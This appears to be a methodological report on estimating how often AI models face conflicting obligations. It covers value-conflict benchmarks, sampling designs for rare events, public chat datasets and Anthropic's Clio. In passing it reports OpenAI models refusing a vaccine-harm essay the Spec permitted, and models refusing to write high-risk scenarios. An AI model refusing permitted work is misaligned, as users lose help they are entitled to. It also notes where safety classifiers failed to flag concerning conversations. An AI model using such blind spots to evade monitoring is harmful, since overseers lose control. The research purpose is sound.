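| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five models answer differently and all of them fail, the problem may be in the Spec. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and often found that the principle "assume best intentions" conflicted with safety restrictions. If someone asks for risky information that has legitimate research uses, helping may break the safety rule, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming best intentions. A developer can add this conflict to its list and look for it in traffic.

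The judges often disagreed with each other. On the same 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Any two of them agreed on about 72% of responses on average, but judges who flagged at these rates at random would already agree on about 52%. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judges covered:

*kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42*

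A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, most disagreements arose because the models interpreted the Spec differently. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response supplied one, and o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy.

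The result therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. Among the scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, the judges flagged all five models in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough.

### Why none of these percentages is a conflict rate

Zhang and colleagues' percentages are shares of invented queries rather than real turns, and a language model wrote every query to contain a trade-off. The 1.1% is closer to a rate of bad handling. It was measured on unusually hard cases and counts only those where all five models failed. The 70,000 cases of wide divergence show how much models differ, rather than how often they face conflicts or handle them badly.

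The values came from traffic, but pairing them at random removed any information about how often each one occurs. With 150,000 pairs and 3,307 values, each value appears in about 91 pairs on average, however often Claude expresses it. Drawing common values more often still wouldn't show how often values conflict, because two values that each appear in 10% of conversations might never appear together, or might always appear together without conflicting.

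Zhang and colleagues also deliberately made the queries harder, which would raise any rate calculated from them. But the models refused to write many high-risk scenarios, so genuine biological and chemical dangers are under-represented, which would lower the rate for those topics. Choosing the scenarios on which models disagree most makes the collection even less like ordinary use.

Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a flawed specification. Models can differ because of their training or abilities, and a conflict that they all settle the same way produces no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found such a case, in which every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec also asked for perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. In a post about the work, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge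 that specification gaps may not be the only cause of the differences, and that the values in their study lean towards those Claude expresses most strongly.

The collection is still a valuable source of candidate types. A team can read the scenarios to find conflicts that its own drafters didn't think of, then count them elsewhere.

### Conflicts from a chosen set of values

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents ConflictScope, a program that developers can use with their own list of values. The program draws two values from the list and generates a scenario in which they conflict. A language model writes the user's message, and the program scores the tested model's free-text reply. The scores from many scenarios give a ranking of the model's values.

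Models favoured protective values such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as user autonomy more, in open-ended conversations than in multiple-choice questions. A developer who measures f_c with multiple-choice questions may therefore get the wrong figure for chat. Putting a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt improved the models' agreement with that ranking by 14%.

Liu, Ghate and colleagues built ConflictScope in response to what they call a scarcity of value conflict in existing alignment datasets, the collections of prompts and responses that developers use to train and test behaviour. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common conflict is in such data. It covers two safety datasets in which each prompt comes with two responses. GPT-4o judged which response each of 21 principles favoured, and in 15–20% of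 cases at least two principles favoured different responses.

Conflicts may still be scarce despite the 15–20% figure, because the test is loose. It counts a conflict whenever the principles prefer different responses out of the two available, even though a third response might have satisfied them all. The figure also isn't a conflict rate for everyday chat, which safety datasets represent poorly.

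Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, later applied ConflictScope to 66 values from Claude's constitution. These make 2,145 pairs, or 2,029 after removing those with very similar wording. The researchers generated 20 scenarios for each pair and kept 11,188 of the 40,580 after quality filtering. Every pair started with the same number of scenarios, so the collection can't show which conflicts users actually run into.

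Each scenario also offers exactly two actions, each supported by a different value. Real conversations often have another way out, as when the airline waives its fee for tickets changed within a day. Before adding a generated conflict to its list, a team should check that ordinary users wouldn't have such an easy way out, or state in the trigger that it is unavailable.

### Instructions that are merely hard to combine

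Some pairs of instructions are logically compatible but difficult to follow together. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls these *soft conflicts*. An example is asking for at least 300 words while forbidding any word to appear twice. A *hard conflict* would be requiring the word "confidential" and also banning it.

Elder and colleagues attached ten instructions to each of 538 queries and used preset constraints to keep out hard conflicts. They then tested the instructions two at a time. For each pair, a model wrote several responses, and they counted those that broke at least one of the two instructions. If c_ij is that count for instructions i and j, a prompt with k instructions has the score:

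*conflict score = (sum of c_ij over all ordered pairs) / k*

With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten. Elder and colleagues take this as a sign that more instructions bring more inherent conflict, which would partly explain why models follow a smaller share of their instructions when given more of them.

In a prompt with k instructions, each instruction belongs to k − 1 pairs, so the score would grow with the length of the prompt even if the pairs were no harder. Dividing the average scores by k − 1 gives between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length, so the average pair is about as difficult in long prompts as in short ones.

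The score also has no baseline for how often a model breaks a single instruction. A model that broke each instruction 12% of the time, independently, would break at least one of two in about 23% of responses, even if the two never conflicted. Llama followed 88% of instructions when given two, so much of its score could be ordinary failure. To isolate the effect of conflict, one could test each instruction alone, calculate how many failures to expect for the pair, and subtract them from the score.

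Soft conflicts are awkward to include in a frequency count because they depend on the model. A better model may follow both instructions, and the conflict then disappears even though the traffic hasn't changed. It is cleaner to list soft conflicts separately and reserve w_c for pairs where no response could satisfy both.

Elder and colleagues also point out that pairwise scores miss conflicts among three instructions. Suppose an operator wants at least 100 words, at most five sentences, and at most ten words per sentence. Any two of these are easy to meet together, but all three are impossible because five ten-word sentences contain only 50 words. A list of only pairs would miss this case, so a team needs to allow an occasional entry with three obligations.

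### Grouping conflicts found in traffic

A team can also start from a random sample of turns. For each prefix, a reader or a language model describes in plain words any obligations that the system can't meet together. The team groups similar descriptions, names each group and writes a trigger for it. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for values. Claude 4 Opus freely named the values in each response, and a program matched each name to the nearest of 26 categories.

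This picks up conflicts that nobody would find in the specification alone, such as an operator's house style that annoys a particular kind of customer. But someone needs to check the grouping by hand, because conflicts with similar descriptions could need different fixes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found a similar problem with values. Similar wording barely predicted how training a model on one value affects another (a correlation of 0.05), while their best measures, based on the model's internal activity, reached 0.45.

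The main weakness of a list drawn from a sample is that it can miss rare types of conflict. A sample of 10,000 turns has a 99% chance of missing a conflict that occurs once in a million turns. The team can add rare types, especially severe ones, from the specification and from generated scenarios, and keep them on the list even if the first count finds none.

The count should use a new sample. If a type of conflict was listed because it happened to turn up twice in the first sample, its rate in that sample will tend to be too high.

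### How broad a type should be

Even if every turn in a type is a real conflict, the type's rate depends on how broadly the team defines it. Suppose that in 500 of a million turns, the user hopes to hear something pleasant that isn't true, and that another type of conflict occurs in 300. The first type is more common, but if the team splits it into business plans (200), creative writing (200) and health (100), each of the three ranks below the other type. Someone could split a conflict this way to make it look unimportant.

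As with overbroad triggers, the full score is harder to distort. Suppose the model handles 2% of business cases badly, 3% of writing cases and 40% of health cases. This gives 4, 6 and 40 bad replies, or 50 in total, and a single broad type with a bad-handling rate of 10% would give the same total. The split is worthwhile here because it shows that most failures concern health. If the parts have similar failure rates and severity and the same fix, the team gains nothing by separating them.

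Very narrow types of conflict also have too little data each. In a sample of two thousand conflicts, nearly all of the 5.5 million possible pairs of Zhang and colleagues' values would have no conflicts. Their 26 broader categories form 325 pairs, which would average about six conflicts each.

The overall share of turns with any conflict also depends on the list. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles is likely to produce more conflict, and that making principles more specific can reduce conflict but leaves more cases in which no principle favors one response over another. Two developers with identical traffic could therefore report very different shares if their lists differ, so each should publish its list as well.

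### Overlapping types and the "other" class

One conflict that Xie and colleagues confirmed involves a user who describes putting her child at risk and then writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." A tagger could reasonably file this as a conflict between reassurance and honesty, and also as one between the user's wishes and a child's safety.

When estimating frequencies, it is best to count a turn under every type of conflict it triggers, because assigning it to only one would make the rates depend on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. If 200 turns trigger one type and 150 trigger another, with 50 turns triggering both, the two counts add up to 350, but only 300 turns contain a conflict. The team should report both totals.

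The score needs more care, because one false reassurance could count as two harms. If the two labels describe the same damage, the team should count it in the severity of only one type. If two types nearly always occur together, the team should probably merge them.

Every list also needs an "other" class for conflicts that fit none of the named types. Without it, a tagger will either assign them to the nearest type, which inflates that type's rate, or drop them, which makes the list look complete. If a sample contains 40 conflicts and six are "other", the named types fail to cover 15% of them.

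Even a small "other" class could contain a single case worse than all the rest, so someone should read its contents regularly and give any recurring conflict a name and a trigger. They then need to relabel the older samples, or the new type will seem to have first appeared in the traffic on the day they added it to the list.

Cases where the tagger can't decide whether there is a conflict belong in a separate "unclear" class. Zhang and colleagues combined "ambiguous" with "non-compliant" when they counted flagged responses, which suited a search for flaws in the Spec. Doing the same in a frequency count would record every doubtful case as a conflict.

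## Sampling conversations when conflicts are rare

Once a team has a list of conflict types, it has to count them in real traffic. Labelling every turn would usually cost too much, so the team labels a sample. This is easy for a conflict that comes up once in fifty turns. But Type B in the worked example, where the user hopes to hear that an unsound business plan is sound, comes up 20 times in 100,000 turns, so a team could label thousands of turns without seeing it. We assume for now that the labels are all correct, so the only errors come from sampling.

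### What the logs contain

The *sampling frame* is the set of turns the team could draw, and it is usually smaller than the traffic the team wants to know about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic summarises the use of Claude from a random sample of a million conversations on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. The sample excludes the Team and Enterprise plans, all customers who use the API (the programming interface), and customers with zero data retention. A conflict count on that frame would miss most conflicts between operators and users, because businesses that build products on Claude generally use the API.

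A bigger sample doesn't correct for turns missing from the logs. Suppose the logs cover 80% of a developer's turns and the conflict rate there is 20 per 100,000. If the rate in the missing 20% is 100 per 100,000, the overall rate is 36 per 100,000, but the team could label every turn in its logs and still report 20.

Language and consent settings similarly limit which conversations can be sampled. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses only conversations from the English-language interface of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. If people who opt out of data collection are more likely to discuss their health or legal troubles, conflicts on those subjects will look rarer than they are.

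Researchers often narrow the sampling frame further when they clean the data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from the 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. The study keeps the 478,498 in English, drops those that ended in an immediate refusal or had an adversarial or explicit tag, and samples 100,000 of the rest. In a conflict count, dropping the adversarial and explicit chats would remove many cases where helping the user conflicts with preventing harm. A team that makes such exclusions should publish them alongside the conflict rate, with the share of turns each one removed.

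### Drawing turns or conversations

The simplest way to estimate a rate per turn is to draw turns at random. If the logs are organised by conversation and the team draws conversations instead, labelling one turn from each, short conversations get too much weight. Each turn in a 20-turn conversation the team draws has only a one-in-twenty chance of being labelled, while the turn in a one-turn conversation is certain to be.

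Labelling one turn per conversation can greatly distort the estimated rate of conflicts per turn. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 41% of the conversations in its dataset have more than one turn, and that conversations average about 2.5 turns. One-turn conversations therefore make up about 59% of conversations but only about 23% of turns. Suppose conflicts occur at a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns in one-turn conversations and 40 per 100,000 in longer ones. The true overall rate is then 33 per 100,000 turns, but labelling one turn per conversation would give an estimate of about 22.

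A team can correct this by weighting each labelled turn by the number of turns in its conversation. Alternatively, it can label every turn in the sampled conversations and calculate:

*rate = conflicts in all sampled conversations / turns in all sampled conversations*

Averaging the separate rates of the conversations would bring the bias back.

When a team labels whole conversations, or many turns from the same user, the usual formula for the standard error can understate the uncertainty because it treats each turn as independent evidence. If the team finds 100 conflicts from 100 people, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. If the 100 conflicts came from ten people with ten each, it is about 32%, because the team has seen only ten people who triggered the conflict.

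Conflicts probably cluster by user. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, so a person who asks for something once is likely to ask again. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of one jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the model's restrictions, from only 211 users. To allow for clustering, the team can compute clustered standard errors, which are based on how much the total number of conflicts per user varies. It can also redraw whole users at random many times and see how much the conflict rate changes.

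A simple random sample of turns doesn't need clustered standard errors if the team only wants the rate for the month it sampled. A team that wants to predict next month's rate should use them even with a random sample, because one person can cause a large share of the conflicts. If one person caused 150 of the sampled month's 200 conflicts and then left, the next month's total could be 50.

Social media platforms face a similar choice of unit when they measure *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explains that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post seen once, because it wants to measure how much people see. Similarly, a team estimating a rate per turn shouldn't remove duplicate prompts before sampling, since 5,000 users pasting in the same template produce 5,000 turns.

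### How many turns a random sample needs

If p is the conflict rate and n the number of randomly drawn turns, the standard error as a share of the rate is:

*relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p)) ≈ 1 / √(n × p)*

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on n × p, the number of conflicts the team expects to find. A standard error of 10% requires about 100 conflicts. If conflicts occur 20 times per 100,000 turns, the team needs to label about 500,000 turns, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 24 per 100,000. Halving the error would require two million turns. Type C conflicts, which are requests for help with mass killing, arise once in a million turns, so even a 10% error would require 100 million turns.

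In a sample of 10,000 turns, a team should expect to find only two type B conflicts. If it finds two, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 2.4 to 72 per 100,000 turns. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would put the lower end below zero, so it shouldn't be used with so few cases.

There is also a 14% chance that the team finds none. It can still calculate an upper bound by asking how high the rate could be before finding nothing became very unlikely. With a 5% cut-off:

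*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n*

By the statistical *rule of three*, finding no conflicts in 10,000 turns means that the rate is probably below 30 per 100,000, so the true rate could still be 20. To show that type C occurs in no more than one turn in a million, the team would have to label three million turns without finding a case.

Platforms often report upper bounds for the same reason. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes a large network where the prevalence of violations can be between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. On many days its reviewers find no violating items, so the system reports a daily upper bound that also allows for labelling errors. Meta publishes only an upper limit for some rare violations and warns that small changes in that limit may not be meaningful. A bound also falls when a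 team labels more turns, even if the conflict is as common as before.

An interval that covers only sampling error leaves out changes in how people label and what they count. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The two ranges don't overlap, but Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter gambling rules slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025.

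### Labelling more of the likely cases

Random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort on turns that obviously contain no conflict. A team can instead use a fast filter, such as a keyword list or a small classifier, to divide the traffic into flagged and unflagged turns, and then label a larger share of the flagged ones. This is called *stratified sampling*, and the groups are called *strata*.

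The raw share of conflicts in such a sample would be far too high. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects it by dividing each labelled conflict by the probability that its turn entered the sample:

*estimated number of conflicts = sum over labelled conflicts i of (1 / π_i)*

Here π_i is the probability of drawing turn i. A conflict that had a one-in-two chance of being drawn counts as two, because on average there is one more like it that the team didn't draw. The estimate is right on average as long as every turn has some chance of being drawn. Dividing the estimate by the total number of turns gives the conflict rate.

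In a hypothetical month with a million turns and 200 conflicts, the filter flags 10,000 turns, which contain 180 of the conflicts. The team labels 5,000 flagged turns and 5,000 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Conflicts | 180 | 20 |
| Turns labelled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Probability of drawing a given turn | 1/2 | 1/198 |
| Conflicts the team should expect to find | 90 | 0.1 |
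| What each one adds to the estimate | 2 | 198 |

About 90% of the time, the team finds no conflict among the unflagged turns and estimates roughly 180. If it finds one, the estimate is about 378, nearly twice the true number. These estimates average to 200, but a team that draws only one sample gets one or the other.

Stratifying still cuts the relative standard error to about 32%, from about 70% for a simple random sample of 10,000 turns. About 96% of the remaining variance comes from the 20 conflicts that the filter missed.

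The 90% case is more misleading because its estimate looks precise. The team has found 90 conflicts among the flagged turns and none elsewhere, and the standard formula gives a total of 180, with a margin of about 26 either way. But by the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 unflagged turns is compatible with almost 600 conflicts among the 990,000. Even if the filter caught only half of all conflicts, the team would find none in its unflagged sample about 40% of the time. It should therefore report the upper bound for the unflagged turns separately and not treat their rate as zero.

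A filter for this purpose should miss as few conflicts as possible, even if it flags many harmless turns. If it caught 198 of the 200 conflicts while still flagging 10,000 turns, the same labelling effort would reduce the error to 12%. If it had to flag 50,000 turns to catch the same 198, the error would be 23%, still below the original 32%.

Some teams label only the flagged turns to save money. Unflagged turns then have no chance of being sampled, and weighting can't correct for that, so the estimate includes only the conflicts that the filter flags.

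### Dividing the labelling budget

To get the smallest error in the total, the team should give each stratum a number of labels proportional to:

*turns in the stratum × √(rate in the stratum × (1 − rate))*

In the example, this means labelling about 2,300 flagged turns and 7,700 unflagged ones. The error falls only from 32% to 28%, so an even split was not a bad choice. Three quarters of the labels go to unflagged turns, even though the team will probably find no conflicts among them, because the unflagged stratum is so large that even a tiny rate there adds up to many conflicts.

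The formula requires the rates that the team is trying to measure, so the team can start with a guess and update it from earlier samples. But if the first sample contains no unflagged conflicts and the team enters a rate of zero, the formula allocates no more labels to the unflagged stratum, and the team will never discover that the true rate is higher. The team can avoid this by using a small positive rate or setting a minimum number of labels for the stratum.

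YouTube divides its sample in this way every day, using results from the previous 90 days, according to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for. A classifier sorts views by risk into four strata, with a fifth for videos that have no score, and trained reviewers check the sampled videos. In Barnett's hypothetical example, 0.2% of a day's views break the rules and YouTube samples 4,000 views. The lowest-risk stratum has 80% of the views and gets 2,098 of the samples, although only 0.05% of its views break the rules. The highest-risk stratum has 1% of the views and gets 256 samples.

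The stratified sample in Barnett's example has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of 4,000 views would have an error of about 0.071 points, and would need about 6,900 views to match the stratified design. The gain from stratifying is smaller than in the conflict example because violations are more common and the scores separate them less sharply from other views. YouTube's actual estimate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett had no access to the underlying data and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviews.

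### Pinterest's daily sample

Stratifying gives all flagged turns the same chance of being sampled, even though the filter usually scores each turn. *Importance sampling* makes turns with higher scores more likely to be sampled. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year to measure prevalence.

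Pinterest's safety models give each image or video a risk score s. If C is the number of times people saw the item that day, its sampling weight is:

*w = C × (s + ε)*

The small constant ε ensures that every item has some chance of entering the sample, even if its score is close to zero. Items without a score get a typical one, such as that day's median. Pinterest draws items with probability proportional to w, and a language model labels them against the written policy. If p_i is the probability of choosing item i in a single draw, and Y_i is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then:

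*prevalence = sum of (C_i × Y_i / p_i) / sum of (C_i / p_i)*

Dividing by p_i undoes the tilt towards risky items, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. In three policy areas, samples drawn with the scores contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another in these areas. It keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't check the figures, but Dobi and colleagues published a simulation that others can repeat.

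In the simulation, 0.5% of 300,000 items break the rules and the budget is 10,000 labels. Sampling by the scores made the interval 46% narrower. Raising the scores to the fourth power concentrates the sample much more heavily on risky items. A fifth of the sampled items were then violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few items with very small sampling probabilities dominated the estimate, as one unflagged conflict did in the invented month. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend favoring risky items only as much as needed to find enough violations.

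They also tested worse scores. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became up to 63% wider. A poor score makes the estimate less precise, but not systematically too high or too low, provided that every item has a chance of being sampled.

An AI developer could use the same design with turns instead of images. People don't view a turn repeatedly, so C is 1 and only the score matters. A long list of conflicts makes this harder, because sampling by a score for medical conflicts won't turn up many refund conflicts. The developer may need several scores and separate samples. Comparing model versions multiplies the work again. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, found that labelling a new sample for every arm of every experiment was too slow and expensive for Pinterest to do by default. Pinterest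 instead learns from one labelled sample how risk scores relate to actual violations and applies that relationship to the full logs.

Developers can borrow these methods, but Meta describes a platform's prevalence as a measure of the violating views that it failed to prevent. For an AI system, the share of turns that contain a badly handled conflict, w_c × f_c, is therefore a closer equivalent than the conflict rate.

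### Public chat datasets as substitutes for logs

Outside researchers usually can't sample a developer's logs, so many use WildChat. Zhao and colleagues collected it by offering free access to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree that their chats could be published. The first full release has just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected from April 2023 to May 2024.

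WildChat is a large sample of an unusual group of people. Zhao and colleagues expect that most users had some connection to the IT community, and people shared links to the service on Reddit forums. They also suspect that anonymity attracted users who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. 10.5% of user turns were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic classifiers, mostly for sexual content. Conflicts between helpfulness and harm prevention are therefore likely to be more common in WildChat than in an ordinary product.

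Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot data from 2024. Among users active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but only 3.5% of Copilot ones, and programming made up 14.5% compared with 5.1%. Travel was more common on Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% on WildChat. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

If researchers know the mix of topics in a product, they can reweight WildChat to match it. To match the light Copilot users, they would count each creative-writing conversation about a sixth as much. This corrects for how often people ask about each topic, but not for differences within a topic. Someone writing explicit fiction on an anonymous site and someone writing a wedding speech on Copilot both count as creative writers, but their requests are likely to cause different conflicts.

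The main alternative, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a million conversations with 25 models. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) note in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that the conversations come from a demo of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and that the dataset has limited metadata. About 78% of its turns are in English, against 53% in WildChat. Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains more conversations that test a model's abilities and limits, while WildChat has many requests for image-generator prompts. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found clusters of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Two researchers who label the same conflict type could therefore get quite different rates from the two datasets.

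A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs until 31 July 2025. But Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later months, caused by large numbers of prompts that used identical templates to request translations or the names in a text. These prompts look more like they came from programs than from people chatting. To avoid most of them, Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024. A researcher who does the same in October 2026 will be working with conversations more than two years old.

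The new release also makes it hard to account for clustering by user. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 IP addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These were about 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, around a fifth of the total. Grouping turns by IP address can therefore count many people as one user. It can also count one person as two if they connect from both home and work.

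The age of the data matters because people now use AI systems for different things and because the conversation prefixes contain replies from older models. About three quarters of the conversations in the first WildChat release were with GPT-3.5-Turbo. People typed into a simple chat window, so the data can't show how often an agent that contacts airlines runs into the fee problem. Researchers have still used WildChat to count tensions between values and to test whether public chats predict rates in production. Even with a million labelled turns and a tiny standard error, a rate from WildChat describes only the people who used a free chatbot on Hugging Face in those years.

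## Counting with privacy-preserving usage analytics

All the sampling methods described so far require someone to read and label turns. But staff often aren't allowed to read the turns they need to count, because users share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots. According to Tamkin and colleagues, only a small number of Anthropic employees can open conversations, and only for limited purposes such as enforcing the usage policy. A study of how often honesty conflicts with users' wishes probably wouldn't qualify. Some conversations are also distressing to read.

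Anthropic built Clio to study usage without anyone reading the chats. Language models read the conversations, and researchers see only named groups of similar conversations and the size of each group. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. (Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.)

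### How Clio works

1. **Sampling.** Clio draws a random sample of conversations. The team can add a yes/no screening question, such as whether a conversation relates to US politics, and keep only the matches.
2. **Facets.** A *facet* is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a small language model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user is asking for, in at most two sentences.
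3. **Removing personal details.** The prompt for open-ended questions tells the model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
4. **Embedding and clustering.** A second model converts each answer into 768 numbers, its *embedding*, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The *k-means* algorithm then sorts the answers into k groups. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
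5. **Minimum sizes.** Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. **Summaries.** A larger model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description.
7. **Auditing.** A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 3 means the details might narrow the person down to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score lower.
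8. **Hierarchy.** A model groups the clusters under broader headings, and then groups those headings, until the top level is short enough to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

### What the 94% accuracy figure covers

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, which the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and summarising such material. In these tests, Clio formed the small clusters itself, but the researchers gave it the correct top-level categories to sort them into.

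People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. The main errors came in long conversations with several requests, where the summary left some out and usually kept the more harmful ones. A count of conflicts based on these summaries could therefore miss a conflict over formatting in a conversation where the user also asked about drugs.

These figures describe how well Clio identifies topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because the original paper didn't validate those. Deciding whether one reply could meet two obligations is also a judgment, and usually harder than naming a topic, so a team would have to measure the accuracy of its conflict labels separately.

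Clio has also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automatic systems that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives, including requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also appeared to miss concerning conversations in clusters with high ratings but few flags. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play with sensitive themes.

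A team could compare two conflict taggers in the same way to find the topics on which they disagree, but this wouldn't show which tagger is right. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the truth, and these correlated well, but not perfectly, with human ratings (0.84).

### A facet for conflicts

Clio can count conflicts if the facets ask about obligations, much as researchers have catalogued the values that Claude expresses in conversations. Clio clusters the answers to open-ended questions but simply tallies the answers to multiple-choice ones. Anthropic recommends multiple choice for measuring how common something is. For each prefix, a team could ask:

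- Which obligations on this list apply to the next reply?
- Could a single reply meet all of them? (yes, no, unclear)
- If not, which conflict types on this list does the turn trigger? (with "other" as an option)

Suppose a user pastes in the first chapter of a dull novel and says she needs to hear that it is brilliant before she sends it to agents tomorrow. The model should identify honesty and the user's wishes as the obligations involved, answer "no" to the second question, and choose a type such as "reassurance against honesty". If 60 of 250,000 sampled turns get that label, the estimated conflict rate is 24 per 100,000 turns, before any correction for labelling errors.

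The team also has to adapt the input. One of Clio's sampling methods draws replies at random, keeps the latest one drawn from each conversation, and passes on the transcript up to and including that reply. Removing the reply leaves a prefix. If few conversations are drawn more than once, the result is close to a random sample of turns.

The model also needs a way to answer that there is no conflict. Anthropic gives the example of a facet for each user's attitude to running, where Claude might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down. Similarly, if the facet is "What is the conflict in this conversation?", the model will find one in nearly every chat. Most turns have no conflict, so even a slight tendency to invent conflicts would greatly inflate the count.

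Such mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's researchers reword their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one facet from the University of Oxford group's results because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them. Testing on chats that employees agree to share might catch some of these problems earlier.

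### Clustering by topic or using a fixed list

If a team leaves the question about conflicts open-ended, the same kind of conflict can end up in many clusters. The model might write "the user wants praise for a weak novel" for one chat and "the user wants to hear that a mole is harmless" for another. K-means may well group the first with chats about fiction and the second with chats about skin, even though honesty conflicts with reassurance in both. Anthropic warns that differences in how Claude describes a behaviour can split one topic across several clusters, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster.

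A fixed list avoids this because the label is the same whatever the topic. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used Clio to match a million conversations to nearly 20,000 work tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. They arranged the tasks in a tree so that the model could start with broad headings and narrow down to a single task. A team with a long list of conflict types could do the same. However, a fixed list leaves out anything its creators didn't think of. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that O\*NET misses new kinds of work, and a conflict list needs its "other" class for the same reason.

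Handa and colleagues mainly classified individual conversations, but they also analysed clusters and report that the cluster analysis supported their results. This is reassuring for broad categories. For instance, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of queries, and a group that large should show up however one divides the data.

Labeling whole clusters doesn't work well for counting rare conflicts. Suppose a cluster contains 900 conversations about writing novels, 14 of which have a conflict between reassurance and honesty. A team will miss all 14 if it labels the cluster "no conflict", and will add 886 false cases if it labels it "conflict". The cluster's description won't help much. The model that writes it reads only 50 of the 900 answers, so there is about a 45% chance that it sees none of the 14. Even if it sees one, it is instructed to write a name that reflects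 most of the answers.

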